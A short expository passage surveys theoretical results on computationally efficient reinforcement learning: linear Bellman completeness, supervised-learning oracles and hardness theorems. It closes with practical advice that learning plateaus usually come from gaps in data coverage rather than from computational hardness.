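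Later work has found efficient algorithms under stricter conditions. One such condition, linear Bellman completeness, requires the average TD target computed from any weighted sum of the features to also be a weighted sum of those features, so regression can always fit it. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this case when the number of actions is fixed. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) addresses large sets of actions when the current state and action determine the next state. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) proves a hardness result under a different assumption about value functions.

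Another approach assumes that supervised learning is available and studies how much of it reinforcement learning needs. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) looks for the weakest prediction subroutines that suffice for reinforcement learning, and *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) measures an algorithm's computation by how many such calls it makes and how accurate they have to be. This approach is closer to deep learning, where each call would be a round of network training. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that gradient descent on a neural network is practical in many cases but has no worst-case guarantee, and recommends judging computational feasibility separately from the number of samples.

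The hardness theorems rule out a fast algorithm that works on every problem of a given type. They do not show that walking, grasping or Atari games are among the hard cases, and the success of deep agents on these tasks suggests that most of their difficulty has other causes. When an agent stops improving, gaps in the data's coverage are a more likely explanation than computational hardness. A team can test for such gaps by adding a small share of fresh data from the agent's own policy.
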